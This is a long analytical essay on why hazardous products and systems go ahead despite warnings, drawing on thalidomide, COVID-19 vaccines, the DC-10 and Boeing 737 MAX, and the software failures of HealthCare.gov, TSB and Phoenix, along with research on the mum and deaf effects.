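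Early in 1961 Kelsey read a report from Britain of nerve damage in people who took thalidomide. She later asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, though nobody had yet told her of any birth defects. In a recollection quoted in WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024), she explained that she was worried because women might take a mild sedative often while pregnant, and because doctors were starting to ask how drugs in general affected children.

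German doctors linked thalidomide to birth defects in November 1961. On November 30, Murray telephoned Kelsey to say that the German manufacturer was withdrawing it and that he hoped the defects were a coincidence. By then, Kelsey and a handful of colleagues had held up the drug for more than a year, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?* reports that Merrell kept its own application open until March 1962.

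But Merrell had already been giving some of its tablets to doctors "for investigational use only", which did not require Kelsey's approval. Time's *The Thalidomide Disaster* reported that 1,231 doctors had them, while officials had thought the number was about 100. These doctors gave thalidomide to about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of them pregnant, and 17 of those women had babies with deformities. Worldwide, more than 10,000 such children were born. Kelsey prevented most of the harm the drug could have done in America, but not the harm from tablets given out before approval.

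Patients could take other sleeping pills while Kelsey waited, and there was no public pressure to approve this one. If thalidomide had turned out to be safe, her delay would have cost Merrell a good deal of money but done the public very little harm.

### Operation Warp Speed, 2020–21

When the US government paid for COVID-19 vaccines in advance, waiting risked more deaths. By January 2021 the disease was killing about 3,000 Americans a day.

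Although factories were already making doses of Covid-19 vaccines, the FDA told manufacturers in October 2020 to follow at least half of their trial volunteers for two months after the last dose before asking for emergency authorisation. That ruled out a vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November, and President Trump complained publicly. The FDA kept its requirement. It authorised Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later, and people began getting injections within days.

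In May 2020 the American government offered AstraZeneca up to $1.2 billion for at least 300 million doses of its vaccine. In September a British volunteer developed neurological symptoms, and the American trial stopped for about seven weeks, although the British one resumed within days. When AstraZeneca announced its American results in March 2021, the trial's independent monitors complained that it had used outdated figures. The company then lowered its estimate of the vaccine's efficacy from 79% to 76%. European regulators were also investigating rare blood clots in people who had received the vaccine.

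By April 2021 the United States had tens of millions of doses of AstraZeneca's Covid-19 vaccine, finished or in production, that were not authorised for use there. The White House offered up to 60 million of them to other countries, provided the FDA first checked their quality. AstraZeneca stopped seeking US authorisation in 2022 without having obtained it.

This does not show that the vaccine was bad. Britain authorised it in December 2020 and relied on it heavily because it had fewer alternatives. When the evidence of clots grew stronger, Britain offered younger adults other vaccines instead.

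The FDA was also willing to waste products it had already authorised. A factory in Baltimore had contaminated some of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's. In June 2021 the FDA told Johnson & Johnson that it could not use tens of millions of doses made there.

### Why some refusals were easier

The regulators in these cases were involved in planning and production to very different degrees. In 1976, the day after Ford's announcement, the head of the bureau that licensed vaccines chaired the meeting that set the manufacturers' targets. In 1954 Workman's laboratory drew up its provisional requirements with help from the manufacturers and Salk, and some cooperation was unavoidable because few other people understood the vaccine. Kelsey, however, had played no part in planning the launch of thalidomide, so she had no plan of her own to abandon. The FDA belonged to one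 of the departments running Warp Speed and was under heavy pressure in 2020. Peter Marks, its senior vaccine official, helped to start the programme but left it early, which made it easier for him to judge the results.

Officials could also act on safety objections more easily when rival products were available. In 1955 they recalled Cutter's vaccine within two days of the first reports, when five other companies had licences to make the same vaccine. They took another ten days to suspend the whole programme. By April 2021 Americans had three authorised vaccines, so leaving AstraZeneca's unused did little harm. In 1976 four companies were making swine flu vaccine, but switching between them could not settle doubts about whether to vaccinate anyone.

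When the government pays for unused stock, a manufacturer loses less if its product is refused, but this protection has a more mixed record. The swine flu manufacturers had it, yet the pressure to use the vaccine came mostly from the government, which had promised it to everyone. In 2021 the government could give its AstraZeneca doses to countries that wanted them, and it had other vaccines to keep its promise.

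These four cases differ in many ways, so they can't show how much each of these conditions matters. They do show that a large stock need not decide the outcome, because regulators refused or delayed products with millions of doses already made, both when delay had minor consequences and when it had severe ones.

### Lives saved and lives risked

Even in 1955, early production probably prevented more paralysis than it caused. In the placebo-controlled part of the trial, polio paralysed 57 of every 100,000 children who got the placebo and 16 of every 100,000 who got the vaccine. The same protection would have prevented about 2,000 cases of paralysis among the roughly five million people who had received vaccine from manufacturers other than Cutter by late May 1955. That estimate is too high, because most of these people had fewer injections than the children in the trial, and the trial took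 place in areas with a lot of polio. But a quarter of it would still be about 500 cases, three times the number that the Cutter incident caused.

This is a good argument for making the vaccine early, but not for releasing it within a day. After the suspension in May, scientists and manufacturers took less than three weeks to agree on stricter tests, using information about failed lots that officials could have requested in the winter. A three-week delay in April would have disrupted school vaccinations, which had to finish before the summer holidays, but it would still have left months before polio cases usually peaked, in late August or early September.

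The quick release did not even save time. When the government reported on what had gone wrong at Cutter, doctors had vaccinated 6.5 million children rather than the planned 20 million, according to Time magazine.

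## How do contracts and aircraft already built affect safety concerns?

Regulators have refused to approve medicines that their makers had already stockpiled. In aviation, contracts have sometimes affected safety much earlier, while engineers were still designing the aircraft, by attaching a financial cost to something the engineers might discover.

Suppose an aircraft manufacturer has promised a customer $300 million if regulators decide that pilots need extra training. A test costing $1 million has a 20% chance of showing that they do. The promise raises the expected cost of running the test from $1 million to $61 million. The manufacturer can avoid the payment honestly by designing an aircraft that needs no extra training. But it can also skip the test, describe a new feature as an old one, or persuade the regulator that the result doesn't matter. If it does any of these, there may be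 no late objection, because nobody has established the facts that would support one.

### The DC-10's cargo door

The McDonnell Douglas DC-10 was a large passenger jet that entered service in 1971. Its rear cargo door opened outwards, so in flight the air pressure inside pushed against the latches holding it shut. A motor closed the latches, and a ground worker then pulled a handle that slid locking pins into place. If the latches had not closed fully, the pins should have stopped the handle from moving. But a worker who pulled hard enough could bend the mechanism and get what Design News' *Designed for Disaster* calls a false lock indication.

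If the cargo door then came open, air rushed out of the hold. The pressure still in the cabin above made its floor collapse, and the flight-control cables ran through that floor. A door had already blown off during certification tests in 1970, according to Time's *Debacle of the DC-10*. On 12 June 1972 another opened on an American Airlines flight near Windsor, Ontario. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, found in *Explosive decompression, American Airlines, Inc., McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA* (1972) that the floor had partly collapsed and disrupted the flight controls. The pilots landed the plane and nobody died.

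The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, could have ordered every airline to modify the door. *DC-10 Case*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that a public order would have helped Lockheed, which was selling a rival jet, and that the FAA then had a duty to promote the industry as well as keep it safe. The FAA's head, John Shaffer, instead made a "gentleman's agreement" with McDonnell Douglas to handle the door through bulletins sent only to DC-10 owners. McDonnell Douglas' *Service Bulletin 52-37* (1972), which called for adding a support plate to the rear door, lists compliance as "Recommended".

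Convair, a division of General Dynamics, had built the DC-10's fuselage and doors as a subcontractor. On 27 June 1972 its director of product engineering, Dan Applegate, wrote a memorandum to J. B. Hurt, who managed Convair's DC-10 support programme. In the memorandum, quoted in MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981*, Applegate said he thought it "inevitable" that cargo doors would come open over the next 20 years, and expected that this would usually destroy the aircraft. He wanted Convair's senior managers to press McDonnell Douglas to fix the floor as well as the door.

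Hurt did not dispute the facts, but replied that Convair had accepted McDonnell Douglas's design approach at the start, so it might have to pay for much or all of the change if it raised the subject now. Convair's managers decided not to pass on the warning.

Applegate suspected that McDonnell Douglas was also waiting, hoping someone else would bear the cost. Both companies could therefore agree privately that the floor was dangerous while each had a reason not to propose a repair itself. A contract that settled in advance who would pay for safety changes would have removed that reason.

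Convair's silence may not have made much difference, however, because McDonnell Douglas and the FAA already knew what had happened at Windsor. Nine days after Applegate wrote, the NTSB asked the FAA to require a better lock and vents that would relieve the pressure on the floor (*Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98*, 1972). A formal warning from the company that built the door would have made these changes harder to put off, but it would have given the FAA little new information.

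On 3 March 1974 the rear door of a Turkish Airlines DC-10 opened soon after take-off from Paris. The floor collapsed, the pilots lost control, and all 346 people on board died. Three days later the FAA ordered immediate modification of every DC-10 cargo door. The order used bulletins that NTSB records date to May, June and July 1972. The version of the order in the FAA's *AD 74-08-04* (1975) requires the work "prior to further flight".

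An order in 1972 might not have saved the Turkish aircraft. It was still at the factory when McDonnell Douglas issued the July bulletin, and the company's records wrongly showed that workers had fitted the support plate. Floor vents would probably have saved the aircraft, because they would have worked whatever caused the door to open.

### A million dollars per aircraft

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a new Airbus. It was an update of the 737 NG, with larger engines that changed how the aircraft handled in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Faulty sensor readings set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both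 aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

The fullest account of how Boeing developed the aircraft is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report without Republican staff, according to CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes*. The report's judgments are harsh, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's emails, which readers can assess for themselves.

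In December 2011, more than five years before the FAA certified the first MAX, Boeing signed a contract with Southwest Airlines, the first American customer. Southwest's pilots flew the 737 NG, and the airline wanted them to be able to switch between the two models. Boeing agreed to pay Southwest $1 million for each MAX delivered if, for any reason, they could not. If the FAA required a simulator course, or more than ten hours of training of any kind, Boeing would also cover the cost of training beyond ten hours.

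By January 2017 Southwest had firm orders for 200 MAX aircraft and options on another 191, so the House Committee estimates that Boeing could have owed it between $200 million and nearly $400 million. The higher figure assumes that Southwest would use every option. Boeing would also have owed the money only as it delivered the aircraft, and Southwest had just 34 of them when the Ethiopian flight crashed. But Boeing had made the same promise about training to airlines in general, without the fixed payment. In July 2014, two years before the FAA reached a decision, it announced that pilots of the older model would not need a simulator course.

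Boeing had told airlines they wouldn't need simulators for the MAX, and that promise became harder to break over time. In February 2015 Mark Forkner, chief technical pilot for the 737, warned the heads of the MAX programme that a simulator requirement would be "unrecoverable" for some early customers, because there were too few simulators. He had a point, since even in January 2020 Southwest had only three MAX simulators for nearly 10,000 pilots. If each simulator ran six three-hour sessions a day, with two pilots in each session, training everyone would take about nine months. But airlines had presumably bought so few simulators partly because of Boeing's promise.

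### How Boeing described MCAS

Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that avoiding simulator training was "a design objective". In May 2013 he sent senior colleagues a list of risks to that objective, including an autopilot change required by MCAS. A few weeks later, employees met to discuss how to describe MCAS. In their notes, they warned of a "greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was new. They planned to present it as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing system that also adjusted the tail automatically. A Boeing engineer authorised to act for the FAA agreed.

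This description was defensible, since the two systems moved the same part of the tail, but it also gave the FAA less reason to look closely. In May 2015 the FAA group in Seattle that set training requirements disagreed with Boeing about simulators. It listed six new systems that might call for more training, but did not include MCAS. The group eventually accepted Boeing's answers about all six.

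In March 2016 Teal and Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the tail at low speeds. Hours later Forkner asked the FAA to let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign. The House Committee said it was unclear whether anyone had coordinated the approval and the request. In a 2021 agreement with the US Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. A jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had never told him about the redesign.

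Boeing also had a test result suggesting that pilots needed more training. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and found the outcome "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes pilots will respond within four seconds. The result appeared in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA or any airline. Boeing maintained that the rules did not require it to.

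Some engineers therefore knew the finding well, but Boeing never treated it as a reason to train pilots differently. This fits the example of a test that becomes expensive because of a promise, although no document the committee quoted shows that anyone withheld the result because of Southwest's contract.

### Features that might have needed training

The training promise also affected decisions about other equipment. In 2013 an engineer proposed a synthetic airspeed indicator, which calculates the aircraft's speed from other data so that pilots can check it against the measured speed. Boeing's 787 already had one. Managers rejected it for the MAX because of its cost and the risk that it would lead to a requirement for simulator training. It is uncertain whether the indicator would have helped the pilots in either crash.

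The following year an employee worried that two new warnings, which would tell pilots about certain problems with the controls, might also require more training. "We told all our customers MAX will only require up to Level B training," the employee wrote, using the FAA's term for training without a simulator. The employee was treating warnings meant to make the aircraft safer as a commercial risk.

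The clearest example is a July 2014 discussion about a checklist. Forkner wanted to describe one pilot action as a basic, intuitive skill because this carried the least risk to the training promise. A colleague feared that younger pilots who relied on automation no longer had that skill. "Probably true," Forkner replied, "but it's the box we're painted into with the Level B training requirements." He accepted the concern but set it aside because of a commitment Boeing had already made.

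The FAA ruled in Boeing's favour in August 2016, and the next month Forkner and his team won an internal award for their part in developing training that did not require a simulator. Boeing still had to stop airlines abroad from choosing simulator training themselves. In June 2017 Forkner told one airline that there was "absolutely no reason" for it and warned that it would burden the airline's operations. That month he also complained to a colleague that Lion Air might want a simulator.

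### Did the contract cause these decisions?

Leverkuhn and Teal told the committee's staff that they had not helped negotiate the Southwest contract and were largely unaware of it. They did not think Forkner had been involved either. If they are right, the $1 million clause can't have influenced them directly. It could still have influenced them indirectly, because people can work towards a design objective without knowing which contracts depend on it. But Boeing might well have set the same objective without the clause, since other airlines also wanted to avoid simulator training. The contract is best seen as an unusually precise measure of what the wider promise to avoid that training was worth to Boeing.

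Both men also argued that the objective was about safety. A pilot who flies the older model in the morning and the MAX in the afternoon is less likely to make mistakes if the two aircraft behave alike. This is a good reason to make them similar, but it doesn't justify playing down a difference that remains.

Paying Southwest would have cost Boeing far less than the crashes and the grounding that followed. Those cost the company more than $20 billion, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Aviation Safety Whistleblower Report* (2021), also written by Democratic staff. The rule for when to delay a launch would have justified paying $400 million to remove a more than 2% chance of such a loss. But simulator training alone would not have removed the risk, because instructors could not have taught pilots to handle an MCAS failure unless Boeing had told them about MCAS.

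Boeing has since conceded much of this. It redesigned MCAS to use two sensors and stopped it from activating repeatedly, and in January 2020 it recommended simulator training for all MAX pilots. When the House report came out, the company said it had "learned many hard lessons" from the accidents and from its own mistakes. Both Boeing and the FAA had maintained that the original certification followed the rules. The committee did not consider compliance much of a defence, because two aircraft of a compliant design had crashed.

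### A fault in aircraft already delivered

In August 2017, five months after certification, Boeing discovered that one of the MAX's standard alerts did not work on most of the fleet. The alert should have warned pilots when the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional display that most airlines had not bought. Boeing decided to delay the software fix until 2020 and release it with a larger version of the aircraft, the MAX 10. Staff drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. By the time of the Lion Air crash, Boeing had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault.

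Neither Boeing nor the FAA considered the alert critical to safety, so waiting seemed reasonable. But Indonesian investigators found that without it, the Lion Air crew lacked valid information about the problem. Boeing had a convenient date for a software release, and the aircraft were already flying without apparent trouble, but no contract explains the delay. Telling the airlines would have taken little effort and let them decide for themselves.

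### Pierson's request to stop the line

By 2018 Boeing had more than 5,000 orders for the MAX and was struggling to build it fast enough. Suppliers fell behind, and workers at the factory in Renton, near Seattle, had to stop assembling some aircraft while they waited for parts. Ed Pierson, a senior manager there and a former naval squadron commander, thought exhausted staff were making mistakes. On 9 June he emailed Scott Campbell, the general manager for the 737, writing "Frankly right now all my internal warning bells are going off" and asking him to halt the line so that staff could catch up.

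Campbell met Pierson five weeks later. Pierson testified that he told Campbell the military would stop production temporarily if it had safety problems like these, and that Campbell replied, "The military isn't a profit-making organization." This is Pierson's recollection of a private conversation, but Boeing clearly did not stop the line. It kept raising production and brought back retired employees to help. Pierson took early retirement that summer.

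Nobody has shown that the conditions he described caused either crash. MCAS was a flaw in the design, so a perfectly built MAX would have had it too. The faulty sensor on the Lion Air flight had been rebuilt by a repair company in Florida, not supplied from Renton, and a mechanic in Indonesia fitted it the day before the crash. The Ethiopian case is more disputed. Ethiopia's investigators blamed the sensor failure on electrical defects dating from production, while their American and French counterparts thought a bird had probably hit the sensor.

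Pierson's warning still deserved a proper investigation, because someone can be right that tired workers and unfinished jobs are dangerous without correctly predicting the next accident. The Senate Commerce Committee also heard accounts of "relentless" schedule pressure on MAX production staff.

The pressure had begun well before production. The programme's leaders kept a clock in their conference room that counted down to milestones such as the first flight. Leverkuhn called it an "excitement generator", and said it also reminded staff that they had a schedule to meet. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from its planned testing of the aircraft's electronics to save money. After the MAX made its first flight, Teal received company stock as thanks for his work. Plenty of well-run projects have countdowns and bonuses, so these details show what managers paid attention to, but not that any particular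 test was inadequate.

### Engineers acting for the regulator

Boeing employed many of the people who checked its designs on the FAA's behalf. These authorised representatives were supposed to protect the agency's interests. Boeing surveyed them in November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification. Of those who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

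The survey did not measure whether the pressure changed anyone's decisions, and people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. But the House Committee found four cases on the MAX in which representatives failed to pass important information to the FAA. Two of these cases concerned the plan to play down MCAS and the delay in repairing the alert. In 2016 another representative raised concerns inside Boeing about false sensor readings and repeated activation of MCAS, both central to the two crashes. Colleagues discounted the concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA. Not all of these omissions broke the rules.

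The FAA would have had difficulty noticing what it was missing. The Senate Commerce Committee cites 2021 findings that the FAA's Seattle office had 25 engineers and technical project managers overseeing about 1,500 Boeing engineers who acted on the FAA's behalf, or about 60 for each FAA employee. Congress had already tightened this system of delegation by then.

### The MAX 7

The MAX 7, the smallest version of the aircraft, spent years waiting for a certificate. Southwest was again the main customer, with 84% of the orders, according to *Boeing days away from first 737 Max 7 delivery to Southwest* (Johnsson and Ostrower, 2026). Boeing began testing the MAX 7 in 2018 and built aircraft for delivery before it had approval. It then found that the engine's anti-ice system could overheat the inlet at the front, and part of the housing could break off.

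Fortune (2024) reported that in December 2023 Boeing asked the FAA to exempt the MAX 7 from the relevant safety standards until May 2026, because it had no fix ready and could not begin deliveries without one. The request had some basis, since larger versions of the MAX had the same problem and the FAA had let them keep flying while telling pilots to limit their use of the system. The MAX 7 would have been no more dangerous than those aircraft. But grounding the larger versions would have taken away aircraft that airlines and passengers relied on, while refusing the exemption would only prolong a wait, so a regulator can reasonably accept a fault in aircraft already in service and refuse to allow it in new ones.

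On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight. The accident did not involve the anti-ice system, but it drew attention to all of Boeing's requests. On 24 January Senator Tammy Duckworth (2024) wrote to the FAA opposing the exemption, warning that debris from the engine housing could pierce the fuselage and endanger passengers. Boeing withdrew its request within a week. Nobody had learned anything new about the fault since December, so the withdrawal probably had more to do with public scrutiny.

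The repair took longer than Boeing had planned. Its earlier attempts created new technical problems, according to Air Data News, and it began certification flights with a redesigned system in April 2026. On 3 August the FAA (2026) certified the MAX 7, after requiring the redesign and changes to the flight-control software and pilot alerts. If the FAA had granted the exemption, it would have run out in May and Boeing would have had to ask for more time. By then Southwest would have been carrying passengers on the aircraft, so refusing a second request would have meant grounding planes already in service.

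About 30 aircraft were already built when the FAA certified the model, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 7*. Boeing (2026) said a team was updating the first of them to the approved design. Southwest may receive its first MAX 7 as soon as 14 December 2026, and Johnsson and Ostrower expect passenger flights to begin next spring. That is about three years after Boeing asked for the exemption.

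Waiting was expensive, but easier to bear than it would have been for a drug company with a warehouse full of pills. Boeing could replace the faulty parts and still sell the aircraft, and Southwest could fly the larger MAX 8 in the meantime.

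## Why do software systems go live over warnings?

A website's owner can launch it with known faults and fix them the same week, which makes a late objection easier to overrule. Boeing, by contrast, could not deliver the MAX 7 until it had finished a new anti-ice system. Whether it is wise to launch software with known faults depends on how it could harm people before someone fixes it.

Researchers who study software projects have also run many experiments on how bad news reaches decision-makers and what they do with it.

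### Why people keep quiet

The psychologists Rosen and Tesser coined the term "mum effect" in 1970, after an experiment in which people were more reluctant to pass on bad news than good. Park (2007), in *Bad News Reporting on Troubled IT Projects*, cites their later explanation that people keep quiet to protect themselves, to spare the other person, or because they think it is the normal thing to do.

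Studies of software projects usually divide the choice to report into steps. Someone who finds a fault first decides whether anybody ought to report it, then whether it is their own job, and then whether they are willing to do it. The heater company's tester could stop at any of these steps. The tester might think two stuck switches in sixty is normal, assume a supervisor will mention them, or know that it is right to speak up but fear the consequences.

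In *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under* (2001), Smith, Keil and Depledge tested these steps with an invented project. They varied how much harm would follow if the project failed because nobody spoke up, and how badly people on the project had behaved. They then measured how reluctant participants were to report the problem inside or outside the organisation. Participants who felt more responsible for reporting it were less reluctant to do so.

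Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016) repeated the study almost exactly in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects* and did not find that result again. As in the original study, people who thought somebody ought to report the problem felt more responsible for reporting it internally. But this time, those who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their chain of command. Seeing the project as riskier did not reliably make people think its condition ought to be reported either. A company therefore can't assume people will speak up just because the danger is serious.

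A close delivery date might make people more willing to speak. In *Overcoming the Mum Effect in IT Project Reporting*, Park, Im and Keil (2008) varied how urgent the problem was and whether an outside supplier had caused it. Their results suggest that managers can encourage reporting by stressing that little time is left to correct defects before delivery. This seems to contradict the argument Meyer cites, that people hide more bad news as a project nears completion, but both may be right. In the experiment a report could still do some good, whereas a tester who expects the launch to go ahead regardless has little reason to risk speaking up.

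Participants were also more willing to report a fault if the supplier was to blame. The supplier's staff have an incentive not to report such faults, so a customer who relies on their progress reports may hear about problems late.

### Why managers ignore what they hear

Keil and Robey named the deaf effect in 1999, after interviewing auditors whose warnings about software projects had no effect. Cuellar, Keil and Johnson studied it in a role-playing experiment, reported in *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects* (2006). Participants received an auditor's report of problems with their project, and the experimenters varied the auditor's credibility. Participants found the report more relevant when the auditor was credible, and those who found it relevant were more willing to change course. The auditor's gender also affected how relevant the report seemed.

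A later experiment, described in Cuellar's *A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (2007), resembled a real go/no-go decision. In it, 105 undergraduates played a project leader whose managers were pressing to launch a system. They had just received a report of serious problems and had to choose between launching the system and holding it for more testing. They took the report more seriously if its writer was credible and had the job of reporting problems. Lee and colleagues (2014), in *The role of a bad news reporter in information technology project escalation*, likewise found that people ignored bad news from someone who lacked credibility or a formal role.

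Managers are partly right to take an auditor's warning more seriously, because they hear many warnings and an auditor has usually looked more carefully than a casual observer. But a junior programmer or a contractor may be the first to notice a late fault, and it is just as serious when they find it.

An official role can also count against the person giving a warning. *Collaborative partner or opponent* (Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur, 2016) reports two experiments in which people were more likely to heed an auditor's warning if they saw the auditor as a partner rather than an opponent. The difference was smaller when the experimenters described the outcomes as losses, which is how managers tend to see the cancellation of a finished system. Top management's support does not reliably help auditors. *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* (2018) reports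 an experiment with 93 accounting students in which such support made no overall difference. It helped auditors whom the students saw as opponents, but may have harmed those they saw as partners.

In his dissertation, *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting*, Cuellar (2009) found that people ignored bad news more often when they had an illusion of control or thought the setting was highly politicised.

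Most of the participants in these experiments were students, and nobody lost a job or a customer over the decision. The experimenters also wrote the stories so that the projects were in trouble. A manager does not know whether a real project is in trouble, and will sometimes be right to overrule a warning.

### HealthCare.gov, 2013

On 1 October 2013 the US government opened HealthCare.gov, a website where people in 36 states could buy private health insurance. Six people enrolled on the first day. The inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) interviewed 86 people to find out why so few had enrolled, and published the results in *HealthCare.gov* (2016).

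The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, had received 18 detailed written warnings between July 2011 and July 2013. Few people saw all of them, and those who understood the software saw different warnings from those who could change the launch date. The consulting firm TurningPoint wrote 11 scathing technical reports but presented them only to technical staff. Another firm, McKinsey, presented its advice only to senior officials, and the technician running the project didn't know about it.

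In July 2013 the site's account-creation feature, an early and fairly simple part, arrived late with 105 defects. This alarmed staff throughout the project, but many still avoided telling their leaders how bad things were. They believed they would succeed in the end, and they were too busy to answer executives' questions. Leaders had also seen so many negative reports that another one no longer alarmed them. The mum effect and the deaf effect can reinforce each other, because people who get no response to bad news have less reason to report more.

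CMS's leaders never formally discussed a delay. Some staff thought the law required the site to open on 1 October, but it only required insurance cover to begin by 1 January 2014. Others feared a delay would help opponents in Congress repeal the law. CGI Federal, the main contractor, told HHS OIG that it did not ask for more time because the White House had publicly promised the date. The promise had stopped people from raising the question, so nobody compared the harm from waiting with the risk of failure. Yet CMS had postponed an earlier website, for Medicare's drug insurance, several times and launched it three weeks late.

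CMS kept the launch date by postponing the Spanish version and the site for small businesses, and by going live without completing an end-to-end test, which checks that all the parts work together. The parts had arrived too late for CMS to finish that test. One technical official regarded the launch as a test, after which CMS would fix whatever had gone wrong.

### A signature for the security risk

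Before a federal computer system goes into use, a senior official must sign an authorisation accepting the risk. On 24 September CMS's chief information security officer, Teresa Fryer, raised concerns that the core of the site did not reasonably meet the agency's security requirements, because testing was incomplete. She later told congressional investigators that she had recommended refusing authorisation.

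CMS's chief information officer would normally have signed the authorisation, which would have lasted between one and three years. He and two other leaders, including Marilyn Tavenner, the head of CMS, decided that this risk needed a more senior signature. On 27 September, Tavenner signed a six-month authorisation that required CMS to monitor the site continuously and finish the security testing within that time.

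This was better than ignoring Fryer. It put the risk on record, named the person who accepted it and set a deadline for the missing work. But the deadline fell after the launch, so the tests could not influence the decision to open the site. Tavenner, who accepted the risk, was also responsible for opening the site on time.

The danger Fryer feared does not seem to have materialised. CMS did more security testing in December, and GAO later reviewed 316 security incidents from the site's first 18 months and found no evidence that an outside attacker had obtained sensitive data. The site failed at launch for other reasons. In some cases, the software queried its database more than 100 times for a task that should have taken one or two queries.

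Officials also got a late warning about this kind of problem on 26 September, when a limited test showed that the site could handle far fewer people at once than CMS had planned for. They drove straight to the company that supplied the computers and asked it to double the capacity in 72 hours. The supplier rented planes to bring in equipment meant for other customers, and by 30 September a CMS official was telling Tavenner that capacity was no longer a critical problem. This was another partial fix, which added machines but left the inefficient software as it was.

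CMS and a group of outside experts had HealthCare.gov working for large numbers of people within two months, and 5.4 million people had chosen a plan by the end of the first enrolment period. This is a fairly good argument for launching a system and then repairing it. CMS got the people and clear priorities it needed because the site failed publicly, after 18 warnings had not secured them. If it had quietly postponed the launch until December, it might have spent those two months without them, as it had spent the summer.

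The site was also unusually easy to repair while it was running. Most people who couldn't enrol in October lost only time, because they could try again in December. Cover did not start until January, and enrolment stayed open until the end of March.

### TSB's migration, 2018

TSB, a British bank with 5.2 million customers, used to belong to Lloyds and kept renting Lloyds's computer systems after the two separated. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move TSB's customers to a version of its own software, which its technology subsidiary, SABIS, would build and run. TSB had a good reason to hurry because it was paying Lloyds more than £100 million a year.

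TSB's board later asked the law firm Slaughter and May to investigate the move. The firm's 2019 report found that managers had started with an end date, late 2017, and planned backwards from it before they understood how much work there was. In September 2017 they accepted that they would miss it. TSB then announced that it would be ready in the first quarter of 2018, although it had not finished its new plan.

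Slaughter and May thought the directors should have asked why TSB expected to be only about four months late when some of the work was already seven months behind. To meet the new date, teams ran stages of testing at the same time. This saves weeks, but testers in a later stage may be checking software that those in an earlier stage are about to change. SABIS also ran important performance tests on only one of the two data centres that would serve customers.

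The bank originally planned to move customers in stages but moved most of them in a single weekend. Before the board decided, SABIS confirmed in writing that it was ready. Its confirmation relied partly on letters from its own suppliers, and some of these described what the suppliers expected to do rather than what they had finished and tested.

TSB moved the accounts on the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018. The data arrived intact, but the new system malfunctioned. Up to 1.9 million people lost access to online or mobile banking, and some customers who logged in could see other people's accounts. Criminals exploited the confusion, and about 1,300 customers lost money to fraud. TSB did not return to normal until December. The failure cost the bank £330 million that year, and 80,000 customers left.

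Slaughter and May concluded that the system was not ready for all of TSB's customers and that SABIS was not ready to run it. TSB disputed parts of the report and maintained that its directors had challenged the executives and taken expert advice. The directors did ask questions, but TSB and Slaughter and May disagree about whether the answers should have satisfied them. Slaughter and May made its judgment with the benefit of hindsight.

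TSB is therefore only partly a case of launching over warnings, because the board also received a good deal of reassurance. The deaf effect can't explain why people believe good news. The supplier, its owner and the bank's executives all wanted the same date, so a director could hear the same assurance from several people without getting an independent opinion.

In December 2022 the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB a total of £48.65 million for failing to manage the move and the risks of relying on SABIS. The total would have been £69.5 million if TSB had not agreed to settle. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not done enough to make sure SABIS was ready, and it criticised his reliance on the suppliers' letters.

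### Phoenix and the missing pay advisers

Canada's government went further than TSB in removing its alternatives. In 2009 it decided to replace a pay system that was about 40 years old and to centralise the work of running it. It eliminated around 1,200 pay advisers' jobs in 46 departments and agencies, and put about 550 staff in a new centre in Miramichi, New Brunswick. The new system, called Phoenix, was supposed to let fewer people do the same work and save $70 million (Canadian) a year.

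The Auditor General's 2018 report called Phoenix "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". IBM, the contractor, had estimated that Phoenix would cost $274 million to build, but the executives in charge had a budget of $155 million and did not ask for more. They cut testing, the schedule and some of the functions, including one for processing retroactive pay. They also cancelled a pilot in which one department would have tried the system first.

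In January 2016 fourteen departments and agencies had significant concerns about Phoenix. The executives knew the system had serious faults, but according to the Auditor General they didn't mention these when they briefed the deputy minister, the department's most senior civil servant, before the launch. Because the deputy minister had no reports from an independent reviewer, the mum effect, a reluctance to pass on bad news, only had to affect a few people to keep the faults from reaching the top.

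Phoenix began paying about 120,000 employees in February 2016. Complaints soon followed, and a union asked the government to wait before adding anyone else. The government added another 170,000 people in April. Some employees went for months with little or no pay, while others were overpaid and had to return the money. By the middle of 2017, the outstanding errors came to more than $520 million.

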